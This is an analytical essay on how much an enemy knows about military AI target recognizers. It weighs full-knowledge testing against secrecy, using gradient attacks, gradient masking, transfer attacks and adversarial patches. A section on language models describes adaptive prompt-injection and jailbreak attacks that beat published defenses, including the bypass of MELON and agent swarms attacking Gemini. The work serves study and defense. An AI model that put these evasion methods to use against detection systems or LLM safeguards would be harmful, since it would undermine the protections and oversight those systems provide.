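# How much an enemy knows about military AI: full-knowledge threat models and the case for secrecy

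## The dispute and the ideas behind it

An AI target recognizer is software that finds and labels military objects, such as tanks or missile launchers, in images from a drone, aircraft or satellite. An enemy who wants to hide those objects may try to fool the software as well as the people who use it. Before troops rely on a recognizer, the program office, the part of a defense ministry that develops and buys it, has to test how well it withstands such attempts. The result depends on how much the testers assume the enemy knows. The enemy might have a stolen copy of the software, or know only that the other side uses such software.

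Academic researchers who study attacks on machine learning usually advise testers to assume that the enemy knows the whole design. Many people who build or assess fielded systems find that assumption unrealistic, above all in the military, where states classify their designs and an enemy seldom learns whether an attempt worked. An image recognizer tested only against uninformed attackers may fail against an informed one, but hardening it against a perfectly informed attacker takes much more computing power and usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images.

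### Models and adversarial examples

A modern target recognizer is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations that turns the pixel values of an image into a result. The network's architecture is the arrangement of those operations, and its weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that the operations use. Together they make up the model. To set the weights, engineers collect training data, in this case images in which people have marked and labeled the vehicles, and run a learning algorithm that adjusts the weights until the network's results match the labels. A classifier gives one label to a whole image, while a detector gives a position, a label and usually a confidence score for each object it finds.

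The model is only one part of a working system. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by academics and industry engineers, points out that other software prepares the model's input, and that further software or people act on its output. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the American research organization RAND, describes a hypothetical US system of this sort, which combines detections from cameras, radar and intercepted signals and has human analysts review the positive ones.

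*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to force a machine learning system into error. In the version that researchers study most, the attacker may change an image *x* only slightly. The altered image *x′* counts as an adversarial example if the model misreads it and D(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε, where D measures the difference between the two images and ε is a small limit. Under one common choice of D, no pixel may change by more than ε. To find such an image, the attacker calculates a gradient, which shows for each pixel whether making it lighter or darker would increase the model's error, and by how much. The attacker then shifts all the pixels accordingly, and often repeats the calculation several times.

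An enemy in the field can rarely edit the pixels inside someone else's sensor, and one who could would have more destructive options. Zhang and colleagues therefore assumed that the attacker had to alter the physical scene with paint, stickers or reflectors. A printed or painted pattern that makes a recognizer err is called an adversarial patch. In one demonstration, the pattern on a 3D-printed turtle led an image classifier to label it a rifle. A military attacker might want the recognizer to miss a launcher, or to report so many false launchers that the analysts run out of time.

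### What different attackers know

The gradient depends on the weights, so an attacker who knows them can work more directly. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, weights and defenses, and can calculate the gradient on the real target. A black-box attacker doesn't know the internals, but can train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target, and prepare the attack on it in the hope that the target will make the same mistake. Researchers call this a transfer attack. A black-box attacker can also use a query attack, which involves trying many inputs on the target and watching how it responds. Partial-knowledge attackers fall between these extremes and might, for example, have the training data but not the weights.

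Zhang and colleagues think that a real enemy would probably fall somewhere in the middle. Query attacks need feedback, and a surveillance system gives outsiders very little. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if only privileged users can see its output. Everyone else may be unable to tell whether, when or why it reacted. Similarly, people in a convoy that passes under a drone without coming under fire may not know whether the recognizer missed them or raised an alert that an analyst chose not to act on.

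Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from the leading security conferences and found that a white-box attacker has the training data in one paper but explicitly lacks it in another, while elsewhere "gray-box" describes someone who knows everything about the model except the training data. They suggest that researchers instead write of perfect, limited or zero knowledge, and state which part of the system the knowledge covers. The second suggestion is important for weapons, because an enemy who has a perfect copy of the neural network still has only limited knowledge of the system if they don't know how the onboard software crops and filters each image beforehand.

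### Kerckhoffs's principle and Shannon's maxim

The advice to assume a well-informed enemy is older than computers and was first meant for an army. Kerckhoffs set out six requirements in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) for a cipher that military commanders could use to communicate by telegraph. He was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, according to Petitcolas (2023) in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. The second requirement is that the system must not depend on secrecy and can fall into enemy hands "sans inconvénient" (without trouble). The third is that users can remember the key without written notes and change it when they wish.

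Kerckhoffs based his reasons on how armies operate. Commanders who share one system indefinitely cannot switch to a new method at any time, as a few private correspondents can. By secrecy he meant the secrecy of tables, codebooks and mechanical devices, expressly excluding the key. He argued that even if no clerk was a traitor, secret material held by many people could be exposed in any engagement that one of them took part in. Cipher machines were indeed captured in later wars. In practice the need for secrecy confined encrypted messages to commanders in chief, at a time when at least one prominent French general wanted them for every column and post. Kerckhoffs urged the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighboring countries were free to copy.

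In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except a key that is easy to change. Kerckhoffs considered the ability to change keys essential, but called it "un avantage trompeur", a deceptive advantage, which an army would be wrong to count on through a long campaign. He also disagreed with contemporaries who thought a wartime order needed only three or four hours of secrecy. A besieged commander's message to the relieving army stays sensitive for longer than that, and an enemy who has worked out a key can immediately read every later message that uses it.

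In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon put the principle more bluntly, assuming that "the enemy knows the system being used". Cryptographers now call this rule Shannon's maxim. His first reason for the assumption was that it makes the mathematics tractable. He answered the objection that a codebreaker often does not know the system by calling the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer has to expect the enemy to find out eventually. He did not say how long that would take, which could matter a great deal for a weapon that has to work only through a single short war. Shannon had worked under official secrecy himself, and Diffie (2015) traces the paper to a 1945 report classified CONFIDENTIAL.

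### Replaceable and fixed secrets

Shannon's theory also shows why a key differs from a design. He treated a cipher as a family of possible transformations, from which the key selects one. An enemy who knows the whole family still has to find out which transformation is in use. If the family has only one member, an enemy who knows the system can read everything, because they have the same information as the intended receiver.

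A cipher key is a replaceable secret. If it is lost, its owner can quickly issue a new one to every unit, and the old one soon loses its value. A fixed secret, such as the wavelengths a sensor can detect or a known blind spot in a recognizer, is part of the design and stays useful to the enemy once it is out. Petitcolas concludes that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a security system should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily.

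Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning. They accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can efficiently generate a new secret after a leak and an attacker cannot extract the secret by querying the system. Random numbers that the defense draws afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed set of numbers added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

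The second condition can be hard to meet even when there are many possible keys. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Yet Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted English are normally enough to leave only one solution.

A model's weights don't fit well as either the key or the system. One could call them a key, since Shannon allowed a cryptanalyst's uncertainty about the system to count as part of the key. A developer can also change them like a key, by retraining the model. But retraining takes time, every fielded unit has to receive the new version, and a network trained on the same images may well make many of the same mistakes. Transfer attacks work because separately trained models share weaknesses. The training data would be even harder to replace.

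### The two positions

Nicholas Carlini, Anish Athalye and Florian Tramèr are among the best-known advocates of testing against full knowledge. Carlini and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that a defense can stay secret, even when the attacker has no access to the model. They add that a defense that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a black-box one, but the reverse is not necessarily true. Their case is partly about accidents. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the fault, but a determined attacker with full knowledge may find it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues broke 12 defenses for language models and called for such defenses to be tested in the same way.

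One can accept all this and still think secrecy has some value. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, defend openness as a general approach but grant that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder. They object to making secrecy the main protection because they think this is risky and likely to create false confidence.

On the other side, Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. They argue that such attacks require a lot of knowledge and that ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective. Secrecy is only part of their case. In their drone trial, they found printed patches difficult to use even when the attacker had complete knowledge of the model, and in a laboratory test, attackers without that knowledge did serious damage.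 They nonetheless advise the department to protect its training data and model details.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), reach a similar view about ordinary companies. They rate white-box evasion "impractical", because an attacker with that much access to a company's systems probably has easier ways to do harm. Robust training, which trains a model on attacked inputs so that it resists them, can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and the resulting model is usually less accurate. They calculate that, if all errors are equally harmful and the cost of training is ignored, the two models break even when *z* = *Ap*, where *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* is the accuracy that robust training gives up. If the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and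 1 percent of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worth using.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that an error caused by an enemy does as much harm as an ordinary one, and Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude. If the enemy-caused error is a hundred times as harmful, which is conceivable when the enemy is hiding a missile launcher, the same equations would justify giving up almost 48 points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues also say that robust models make sense after a theft of data and when users receive a copy of the model that they can take apart. The military counterparts are espionage against a contractor and a drone that comes down in enemy territory with its model on board.

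Other skeptics accept that the attacks work but would spend the money elsewhere. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, predicts that attackers will mostly get in through insecure software. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter advising the US Air Force, also calls strong cyber defense the first line against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

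The two camps are often answering different questions. Nasr and colleagues write that they are studying whether a defense is effective, not how hard it is to break. Zhang and colleagues want the Department of Defense to estimate how an enemy could feasibly influence its models and what the attempt would cost. A recognizer may well fail the researchers' test and still be in little danger if no enemy is likely to learn enough to exploit the flaw. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it legitimate for researchers to study attackers with perfect knowledge, and for companies, which pay for each evaluation, to deal with common threats first. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that a spam filter whose attackers cannot access the model needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car.

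They do disagree on one factual question, whether a design can stay secret. A program office that relies on classification assumes that it can, at least while the system is in service. Whether that assumption is sound depends on what enemies have managed to capture, steal, buy or work out.

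## Why researchers test against an attacker who knows everything

Researchers assume the attacker has full knowledge partly because they expect secrets to leak, and partly because they have seen many defenses fail. Since the mid-2010s they have published dozens of defenses for image classifiers that passed their inventors' tests. Other researchers then broke many of them, usually by adapting a known attack to the specific defense.

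### How a gradient attack works

To train a network, engineers need a measure of how wrong it is, called the loss, *L*. A common choice for a classifier is *L* = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If a network gives "tank" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a tank, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images, whereas an attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise the loss.

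The attacker starts by calculating the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓ*L*. This takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back, and gives a number for every pixel value, positive where a lighter pixel would raise the loss and negative where a darker one would. The attacker moves every pixel by a small step α in the harmful direction. Because the gradient is accurate only close to the current image, the attacker then calculates it again and takes another step. Whenever a pixel strays more than ε from its original value, the attacker moves it back to the limit. The whole procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD):

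*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*)) )

Here *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, *f* is the network, *y* is the correct label and Π is the operation that enforces the limit. Suppose a pixel starts with a brightness of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, with α = 2 and ε = 8. Four upward steps take it to 128, and Π keeps it from going higher.

Such small changes can do a lot of damage because there are so many of them. If a network just multiplied each pixel value by a weight, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, and added up the results, moving each pixel by ε in the worst direction would change the total by ε(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|). A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so shifts too small to see add up to a large change in the total. Real networks are more complicated, but they behave roughly like such a sum when the input changes only slightly.

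### How a defense can hide the gradient

Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the network, hoping to erase an attacker's small changes. The defended system calculates *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* is the rounding step and *f* is the network. By the chain rule, its gradient is the network's gradient multiplied by the slope of *g*. That slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps between rounded values, so the gradient is zero for nearly every pixel and PGD has no direction to follow. A test with ordinary PGD will therefore show high robust accuracy (the share of test images still classified correctly under attack), even though the network may be about as easy to fool as before.

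Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 how to get around it. Their attack runs the real system forward, including the rounding, to get the true loss. To compute the gradient, it then replaces the rounding step with a similar function that has a usable slope. The straight line *g*(*x*) = *x* is good enough for this, because its slope of 1 lets the network's gradient reach the image. If a defense relies on random noise or cropping, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

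Both methods are adaptive attacks, which require the attacker to know what the defense does. An inventor who tests a defense only with a standard attack cannot tell whether the network resists the attack or just hides the information the attack relies on.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, records each model's robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. One defense from 2020, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, which makes the output change abruptly. Its robust accuracy against AutoAttack was 18.5 percent. Testers lowered this to 7.4 percent, mainly by restarting a query attack 30 times, and an attack designed for the defense left a related model with 0.16 percent. The robust accuracy of MeanSparse, a defense from 2024, fell much less, from 75.28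 to 73.10 percent, when testers used the method of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner.

RobustBench's maintainers restrict the use of randomness and internal optimization loops on the leaderboard because, according to their documentation, these often only make gradient attacks harder. Software can also detect some gradient masking. A testing tool described in *Auto-ART* (2026) flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients.

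### The record of broken defenses

Carlini and Wagner broke ten defenses in 2017. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) credits Athalye, Carlini and Wagner with breaking eight in 2018, though their own paper reported six complete breaks and one partial break among nine defenses. It also credits Tramèr and colleagues with breaking 13 in 2020. Croce and colleagues broke nine more in 2022. Altogether, later analysis showed that more than 30 peer-reviewed defenses were ineffective. Breaking a single defense became so routine that researchers stopped regarding it as a contribution, and papers on attacks now usually identify a failure that many defenses share.

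Robust training has held up better. A version from 2018 still has a robust accuracy of 44 percent on RobustBench, while two other defenses, from major conferences in 2019 and 2020, have less than 0.3 percent. According to Nasr and colleagues, robust training gives meaningful robustness only if it searches for the worst changes at every stage, and only against the kinds of changes it searched.

Breaking defenses used to take scarce expertise. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents the paper and code for each of 51 real implementations of image defenses. The best agent broke 21 percent of them in March 2025. In the paper's final version, later that year, a group of agents broke 37 percent, along with 87 percent of a set of simplified teaching examples. The models behind those agents are now more than a year old. *Claudini*, a 2026 conference paper, describes agents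 that devised new white-box attacks on language models. One attack succeeded on up to 80 percent of a set of dangerous weapons queries, compared with less than 50 percent for existing methods. An enemy who obtains a recognizer's weights may therefore need few specialists to exploit them.

### Adaptive attacks on language models

The same dispute about testing has returned with language models. Their developers worry about jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses against these attacks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defense, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses.

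| Type of defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defenses) | Adds or repeats instructions in the text given to the model | Above 95 percent for all three |
| Training (3) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96 to 100 percent |
| Filtering (4) | Uses a separate model to screen text | 71 percent for one, above 90 percent for the others |
| Secret knowledge (2) | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 76 percent for one without knowledge of the check, 95 percent with it; the other also failed |

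Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack, all of which repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and used the best attempts to write new ones. Gradient attacks are still unreliable on text because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed slightly, although one succeeded 96 percent of the time against a prompting defense. The second method used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for successes. The third used a language model to rewrite the most promising texts over many generations in search of a successful attack. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69 percent of cases and the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them, even though they had only limited information about the systems.

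Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs for the assumptions that the attacker adapts to the design of the defense and has plenty of computing power. Only the assumption about adapting resembles Kerckhoffs's second requirement, which concerned what the enemy knows. The assumption about computing power is closer to the approach of modern cryptographers, who define security against every attacker within some very generous limit on computation.

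MELON, one of the secret-knowledge defenses, shows roughly how much it helps to keep a design secret. It runs the model once with the user's request and once with a hidden request to summarize the retrieved material. If the model tries to take the same action both times, such as sending an email, the instruction probably came from the retrieved material. An attacker who did not know the design still succeeded 76 percent of the time, by happening to find texts that worked only in the first run. An attacker who knew the design added an instruction to behave normally if the task was to summarize, and succeeded 95 percent of the time.

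*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports a much smaller test, in which a detector of prompt injections caught 19 of 20 attacks while its table of interchangeable words was secret, but none of 20 once the attacker knew the table. The uninformed attacker against MELON could try many texts and see how each one scored, which an enemy facing a classified sensor usually could not do.

By the fall of 2026, human contestants also rarely succeeded against the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks collected in one public contest worked less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models. The Google DeepMind team then built an automated attacker, a swarm of AI agents in eight teams of two that shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. In 100 scenarios, the swarm tried to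 make a model take a harmless action unrelated to its task, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutoring session. Each agent could test 20 texts per scenario, giving the swarm up to 320 tries.

Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of seven models, withstood the swarm in 66 scenarios. The other six withstood it in one to ten. The result depended heavily on the attacker's ability. When the attacking agents ran on the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon withstood the first 150 tries in every scenario, but when they ran on Argon itself, it withstood that many in only 87. Letting the weaker attacker read Argon's reasoning lowered the model's resistance from 100 to 92 percent. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini. In a smaller test on an older Gemini model with those protections on, the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, with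 at most 25 tries at each.

None of these agents had the target's weights. Their success shows how much an attacker can learn from feedback, and it is only indirect evidence about the value of full knowledge.

### What carries over to cameras and other sensors

These results are about language models, and the percentages don't show how often a target recognizer will fail. The attackers could send text directly to the model and see its response, often hundreds of times. An enemy trying to fool a drone can rarely send inputs directly to its recognizer or see the results.

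Of these experiments, the one closest to an attack on a camera-based system tested AI agents that use websites by looking at screenshots. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker the design of each defense but not its weights, and up to ten rounds of feedback. The attacks succeeded about 92 percent of the time. But the attacker worked mostly by rewording pop-up messages, and the rules excluded changes to individual pixels. This attack has no direct counterpart against a recognizer that only looks for vehicles, because it does not follow written instructions.

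The difference can also favor the attacker. Gradient attacks work much more reliably on images than on text, so an enemy with a recognizer's weights could calculate a harmful pattern more easily than an attacker could find a harmful sentence. The enemy would still have the trouble with printed patches that RAND had in its drone trial.

The lesson about testing does apply to military AI. If a contractor tests a recognizer only against a fixed collection of patches, a good result doesn't show whether the recognizer would also resist other patches.

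### Robust accuracy today

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. In the usual test, the attacker may change each color value by at most 8 levels out of 255. As of April 2026, the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard classified 93.68 percent of ordinary images correctly and 73.71 percent of attacked ones. An undefended model scored 94.78 percent on ordinary images and 0.0 percent on attacked ones. The best accuracy on attacked images is up from about 44 percent for the 2018 version of robust training, but the newest entries on the leaderboard date from 2024.

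ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories, and attackers are usually limited to changing each pixel value by 4 levels out of 255. The best model in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) scored 83.9 percent on ordinary images and 71.0 percent under attack. Swin-L, one of the leading models chosen for *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026), scored 79.7 and 62.3 percent on the same two measures. Undefended models can reach 91 percent on ordinary ImageNet images, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

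These scores measure resistance only to faint changes spread over the whole image, not to a patch, which changes a small area completely, or to a net thrown over a vehicle. Reznik and colleagues showed how robust models can fail outside the limit. They used an image generator to create pictures on which two robust models disagreed, in categories that included military planes and container ships. The search needed only the models' outputs, not their weights. They showed the pictures to 60 people and 17 other robust models. The models matched an individual person's choice 67.3 percent of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3 percent of the time.

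### The case for full knowledge and its main difficulty

The simplest argument for testing against an attacker with full knowledge is that it covers every attacker who knows less, since learning more about a system never rules out an attack. If *R*(*K*) is the accuracy that remains under the most damaging attack possible with knowledge *K*, then *R*(full) ≤ *R*(*K*) for any *K*. A program office that knows *R*(full) does not have to guess what the enemy has stolen, or test again after a leak. Secrecy also does not remove a weakness, and the uninformed attacker found one in MELON by trial and error.

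Testers never know *R*(full) in practice, because they measure only how well a system holds up against the attacks they tried, and the true figure may be lower. The defense k-Winners-Take-All did better against standard gradient attacks than against a query attack that needed no gradient. A careless test with full knowledge can therefore overstate how well a system will hold up even against an attacker who has never seen its weights. Nasr and colleagues accept that a test can show that a defense is broken but can never prove that it is sound.

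The comparison with cryptography has a more serious problem. Kerckhoffs's principle is useful in cryptography because some ciphers satisfy it. The design of AES, a widely used cipher, is public, but the US government trusts it with classified information as long as the keys stay secret. A program office can therefore require a cipher to meet this standard, but it can't require the same of a recognizer, because no vision model keeps its full accuracy against an attacker with complete knowledge, even when the attacker makes only changes too faint for a person to notice.

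Some models come with a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can alter certain results, whatever the attacker knows. But one such 2020 model on the RobustBench list has a proof for only 32.24 percent of the test images and classifies only 44.73 percent correctly when nobody is attacking. An armed force that required models to pass the full-knowledge test could not field any of these models.

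Researchers reply that the test is still the best way to compare defenses. It separates a model that keeps 70 percent of its accuracy from one that keeps none, which weaker tests often fail to do. Nasr and colleagues also reject the idea that a defense is good enough if it makes an attack expensive. Breaking a good cipher would take more computation than any existing technology can supply, but a cluster of ordinary graphics processors, which a state could easily afford, could break many machine learning defenses in a day.

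These researchers do see some use in imperfect defenses. Nasr and colleagues say that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, and Kurakin and colleagues recommend several layers of protection rather than relying on the model alone. For a surveillance system, the other layers might be a radar to check the camera's detections, or an analyst who also looks at some of the images in which the recognizer found nothing.

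This is a good reason to run the test and to distrust a contractor who hasn't run it. But it doesn't establish how much accuracy a program office should give up for a better score, because an undefended model that scores zero against a perfectly informed attacker may do much better against one who has never seen its weights.

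## How much an attacker loses by not knowing the design

Researchers have measured how much weaker an attack becomes when the attacker has to prepare it on a surrogate model instead of the real target, and their results range from slightly weaker to nearly useless. In most of these studies, the attacker could alter the image directly. An enemy who has to paint or print the alteration and get it in front of a camera faces an additional difficulty, even if they have stolen the whole design.

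### How a transfer attack works

An enemy who wants to hide trucks from a drone's recognizer could train a surrogate model on their own aerial images, find a pattern that makes the surrogate miss the trucks, and paint that pattern on the real ones. They could not test it on the drone first.

Success depends on how similar the two models' gradients are. Take a single step in which the attacker moves every pixel by ε. With the target's weights, the attacker could raise the target's loss by about ε(|*g*₁| + … + |*g*ₙ|), where *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the target's gradient values. With the surrogate's gradient, some pixels move the wrong way and lower the loss. The total rise is then about

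ε(2*a* − 1)(|*g*₁| + … + |*g*ₙ|)

where *a* is the share of the sum in brackets that comes from pixels on which the two gradients have the same sign. For two unrelated models, *a* is about one half and the attack achieves nothing. If *a* is 0.75, the attack has half its full effect. That may be plenty, because a full-strength attack often raises the loss much further than it needs to.

Separately trained models usually agree more than chance would predict, because they learn from similar images and rely on the same features. Many also start from the same public pretrained model. They agree less if they differ in structure, in the categories they distinguish or in the images they learned from. A long attack on one surrogate can also exploit quirks that only the surrogate has.

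Attackers can limit this last problem by preparing one pattern against several surrogates, as *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes. The same paper reports that patches trained on low-resolution photographs usually do badly in high-resolution driving scenes. An enemy may therefore need to know about the camera as well as the network.

### RAND's experiment on the value of knowledge

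In 2022, Zhang and colleagues at RAND measured how much each piece of knowledge helped an attacker. They trained a simple three-layer network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and it classified 73 percent of ordinary images correctly. They then attacked it five times, each time assuming the attacker knew something different.

An attacker without an exact copy of the model had to train a surrogate. An attacker who did not know the architecture guessed wrong and used a smaller network, and one who did not have the training data assembled their own. In every case the attacker could change every pixel and used the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of the kind described above.

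| What the attacker had | Accuracy points lost | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the model | 65 | 8 percent |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10 percent |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15 percent |
| Training data only | 57 | 16 percent |
| Neither | 55 | 18 percent |

Complete secrecy preserved 10 percentage points of accuracy. The attacker who knew nothing about the model still did about 85 percent as much damage as the one who had a copy of it. Even the best-protected version did little better than random guessing, which would be right 10 percent of the time with ten categories. Zhang and colleagues judged that either loss of accuracy would be enough to disrupt an operation.

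An attacker who had the data and the architecture but not the weights lost only 2 points. If the architecture was also hidden, the attacker lost another 6 points; if the data was hidden instead, the attacker lost another 5. Once one of the two was secret, hiding the other lowered the result by only 2 or 3 more. These differences are too small to show which secret an armed force should protect first. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving priority to the weights and the training data, but they concede in a note that leaked details helped the attacker only slightly in this experiment, and that the Department of Defense should weigh the cost of protecting such details.

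They also tested whether the uninformed attacker had done well only because its training images were so similar to the target's. When they heavily blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor, the target's accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 percent.

The experiment is too simple to show how much secrecy would protect a real recognizer. The researchers had to train many versions of the network, so they chose one that was quick to train but weak even for its time. They suggest that the attacker's surrogate was very similar to the target because the CIFAR-10 images are so alike. An enemy who has to guess what images another country's air force has collected could do much worse.

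The one-step attack probably understates the value of a stolen copy. An attacker with the weights could repeat the step and lower the model's accuracy from 8 percent to about zero, as PGD does with other undefended models. If the uninformed attacker gained nothing from the extra steps, secrecy would preserve about 18 points of accuracy instead of 10. Zhang and colleagues present their figures as a demonstration and recommend that the department repeat the test on the models it uses.

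### A study with much lower success rates

Raff and colleagues, who advise most companies against robust training, cite a far larger benefit from secrecy. They write that attacks with imperfect knowledge succeed at most 33 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for white-box attacks. Their source, *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), which Raff co-wrote, supports a narrower claim.

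Richards and colleagues considered an attacker who cannot query the target model, has only one attempt and does not know exactly which categories the target distinguishes. They split standard image datasets between the target and the attacker's surrogate model, so that the two shared anywhere from none to all of their training images and from two to all of their categories. Both models had the same architecture. The attacker ran projected gradient descent (PGD) for up to 1,000 steps.

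The paper measures success by how many accuracy points the target loses. If a target classifies 60 percent of ordinary images correctly, even a perfect attack scores only 60. So a score of 33 doesn't mean that a third of the attempts worked, and it isn't comparable with a 100 percent success rate. The text reports no white-box result of 100 percent. The paper's highest score on Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, was at least 35. On the same scale, RAND's least informed attacker scored 55.

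Missing knowledge can't fully explain why these scores were so much lower than RAND's. The 35 came from a trial in which the two sides shared half their categories and three-quarters of their images, and trials in which they shared slightly more scored lower. Sharing more images clearly helped the attacker on Mini-ImageNet (correlation 0.82) and on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories (0.81), but on CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.43. Richards and colleagues say they have no theory to explain the pattern. The length of the attack may be part of the reason, since 1,000 steps give an attacker far more chances than one step does to exploit quirks of the surrogate.

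The most useful finding for a military planner may be that the attacks were unpredictable. When the two sides had few categories in common, the results varied widely from one run to the next. A commander deciding whether to move a launcher in daylight must allow for the chance that its painted pattern, which nobody has tried on the enemy's recognizer, will fail. Secrecy may therefore deter the attempt even if the attack would have worked on average.

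Attackers can reduce this uncertainty. Richards and colleagues developed a version of PGD that hides a random selection of the surrogate's categories, calculates the step, and averages the result over 100 such selections, so that the attack cannot depend on confusing two particular categories that the target may not have. This made the attack's success rise steadily with the share of common images and gave the attacker a usable minimum estimate. The experiments took about 3,700 hours of graphics-processor time, which a state could easily afford.

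Unexpectedly, when both sides used robust training, the targets were usually less accurate under attack than ordinary models, by as much as 5.9 points. This complicates the case for full-knowledge testing, because a recognizer that is more accurate than another against a fully informed attacker may be less accurate against an uninformed one. A program office that chooses on a full-knowledge test alone could pick the recognizer that does worse against its actual enemy.

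### Transfer between detectors

Both studies attacked classifiers. More recent work has tested detectors, which are closer to what a drone would carry. *AdvSerial* (2026) describes patches that hide pedestrians from roadside cameras. A patch prepared on one version of YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors, worked 87 percent of the time on another version. But patches prepared on YOLO models worked only 4 to 30 percent of the time on Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one.

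Success also depended on which detector the patches were prepared on and which they were used against. Patches prepared on D-DETR, which uses the transformer architecture, fooled YOLO models about 74 percent of the time, but patches prepared on YOLO models fooled D-DETR only 16 to 62 percent of the time. An enemy who knows the detector's family may have most of what they need, while one who guesses wrong could lose nearly all of the attack's effectiveness or rather little of it.

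Better attack methods may make the detector's family less important. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches made against YOLO models also worked well against Faster R-CNN, and vice versa. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested camouflage patterns on several versions of YOLO and found that they lowered average precision, a detection score that runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.37 on average.

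An attacker who prepares a patch for the wrong kind of task does much worse. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches designed to fool classifiers lowered the scores of five detectors by only 3 to 4 points. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a detector both finds and labels objects. Adding noise to the images increased the loss to 16–21 points, but the detector results don't show how much noise alone would have lowered the scores.

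Sometimes the target's own weaknesses matter more than the attacker's access. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) simulated printed decals on vehicle roofs, seen from above. They designed the decals with full access to two models and tested them on nine others. Some of the models were detectors, and others were segmentation models, which classify each pixel.

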